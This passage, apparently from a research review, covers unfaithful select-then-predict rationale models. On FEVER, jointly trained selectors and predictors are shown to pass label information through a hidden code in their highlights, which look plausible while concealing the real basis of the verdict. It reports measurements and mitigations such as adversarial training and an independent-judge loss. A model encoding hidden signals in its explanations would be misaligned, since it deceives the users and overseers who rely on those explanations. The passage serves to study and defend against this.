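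Jacovi and Goldberg call such highlights "Trojan explanations". According to *This Reads Like That* (2023), they also describe a less obvious failure, in which the selector first chooses an answer and then picks text that strongly suggests it. A user would find this hard to notice because the highlight looks sensible.

*Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) showed on FEVER that trained models can do this. The selector, a version of VIB, chose 10% or 20% of the words from the claim and document combined, and Holvoet added a penalty for choosing words from the claim. The predictor then had to judge a claim it couldn't see, which should be nearly impossible. A BERT model trained on the documents alone was right only 56% of the time on a test set where guessing gives about 50%.

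The predictor still reached 80% accuracy when none of the claim was selected. Since its input didn't include the claim, the choice of document words must have carried some information about the verdict. For one claim about the Indonesian province of Papua, the highlight consisted almost entirely of "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia" repeated several times, and the verdict was correct.

Holvoet couldn't find the code, but some of the signal may be simpler than a code, because the selected words can hint at the claim. For the claim that Harris Jayaraj is Indian, the selector picked "Harris", "Jayaraj", "Indian" and "Telugu" from the document, and a predictor might guess the claim from those words. Even then, the selector would have compared the claim with the evidence, and the highlight would not show how.

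To measure the problem, Holvoet gives the same highlights to a BERT model trained separately on full texts:

unfaithfulness = accuracy of the original predictor − accuracy of the separate model

The best runs with the penalty scored 82% on the validation set, 33 points above the separate model's 49%. Part of this gap is probably because the separate model had little or no training on scattered words, so the 80% accuracy without the claim is the more convincing result.

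Models can also develop this behaviour without the penalty. Some of Holvoet's ordinary models selected only 2% to 4% of the claim and still got 75% to 77% of the test verdicts right. Others, trained in the same way from different random starting values, selected more than 90% of the claim.

### Making the code harder to learn

Joint training makes this possible because the selector and predictor can develop a code that only they share. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) shows that a link between selected text and label can arise even when the original data has none. For example, if a selector happened to pick full stops more often from positive reviews, the predictor could learn that a full stop means "positive". The paper proposes using an attack to find such links, then training the predictor not to learn them. In tests on text and graph classification, this method outperformed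 other recent select-then-predict methods.

The earlier paper *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) proposes having the selector explicitly predict the label and use that prediction to choose the text. An opponent model tries to predict the label from the remaining text, and the selector learns to leave nothing useful there. This method is better at preventing missing evidence than at preventing hidden codes, since a selector can include all the evidence and still signal its predicted label through a code.

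Jacovi and Goldberg instead suggest predicting from the full text first, then expanding a highlight until the model makes the same prediction from the highlight alone. This method doesn't present the highlight as the only basis for the verdict. On FEVER, though, even a poor highlight may lead to the same prediction because of the claim's wording.

Another option is to use an independent judge. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced EVAL-X for this purpose, but Hsia and colleagues found that highlights encoding the prediction can also pass it.

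Holvoet used an independent BERT model during training as well as testing. An extra loss term penalises the squared difference between the predictor's output and the BERT model's output on the same highlight, which discourages the predictor from relying on a private code in the highlights.

| Share of words selected | Extra loss | Average unfaithfulness | Average overlap with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
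| 10% | No | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 10% | Yes | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 20% | No | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 20% | Yes | 0.03 | 0.26 |

Unfaithfulness fell partly because the extra loss trains the predictor to agree with the model that later tests it. The overlap with human marks is more informative, since nothing in the training rewarded it. On average, blocking the code made the highlights both more faithful and somewhat more plausible. But among the models that selected 10% of the words, the one with the best validation accuracy had lower unfaithfulness and more overlap with human marks when trained without the extra loss.
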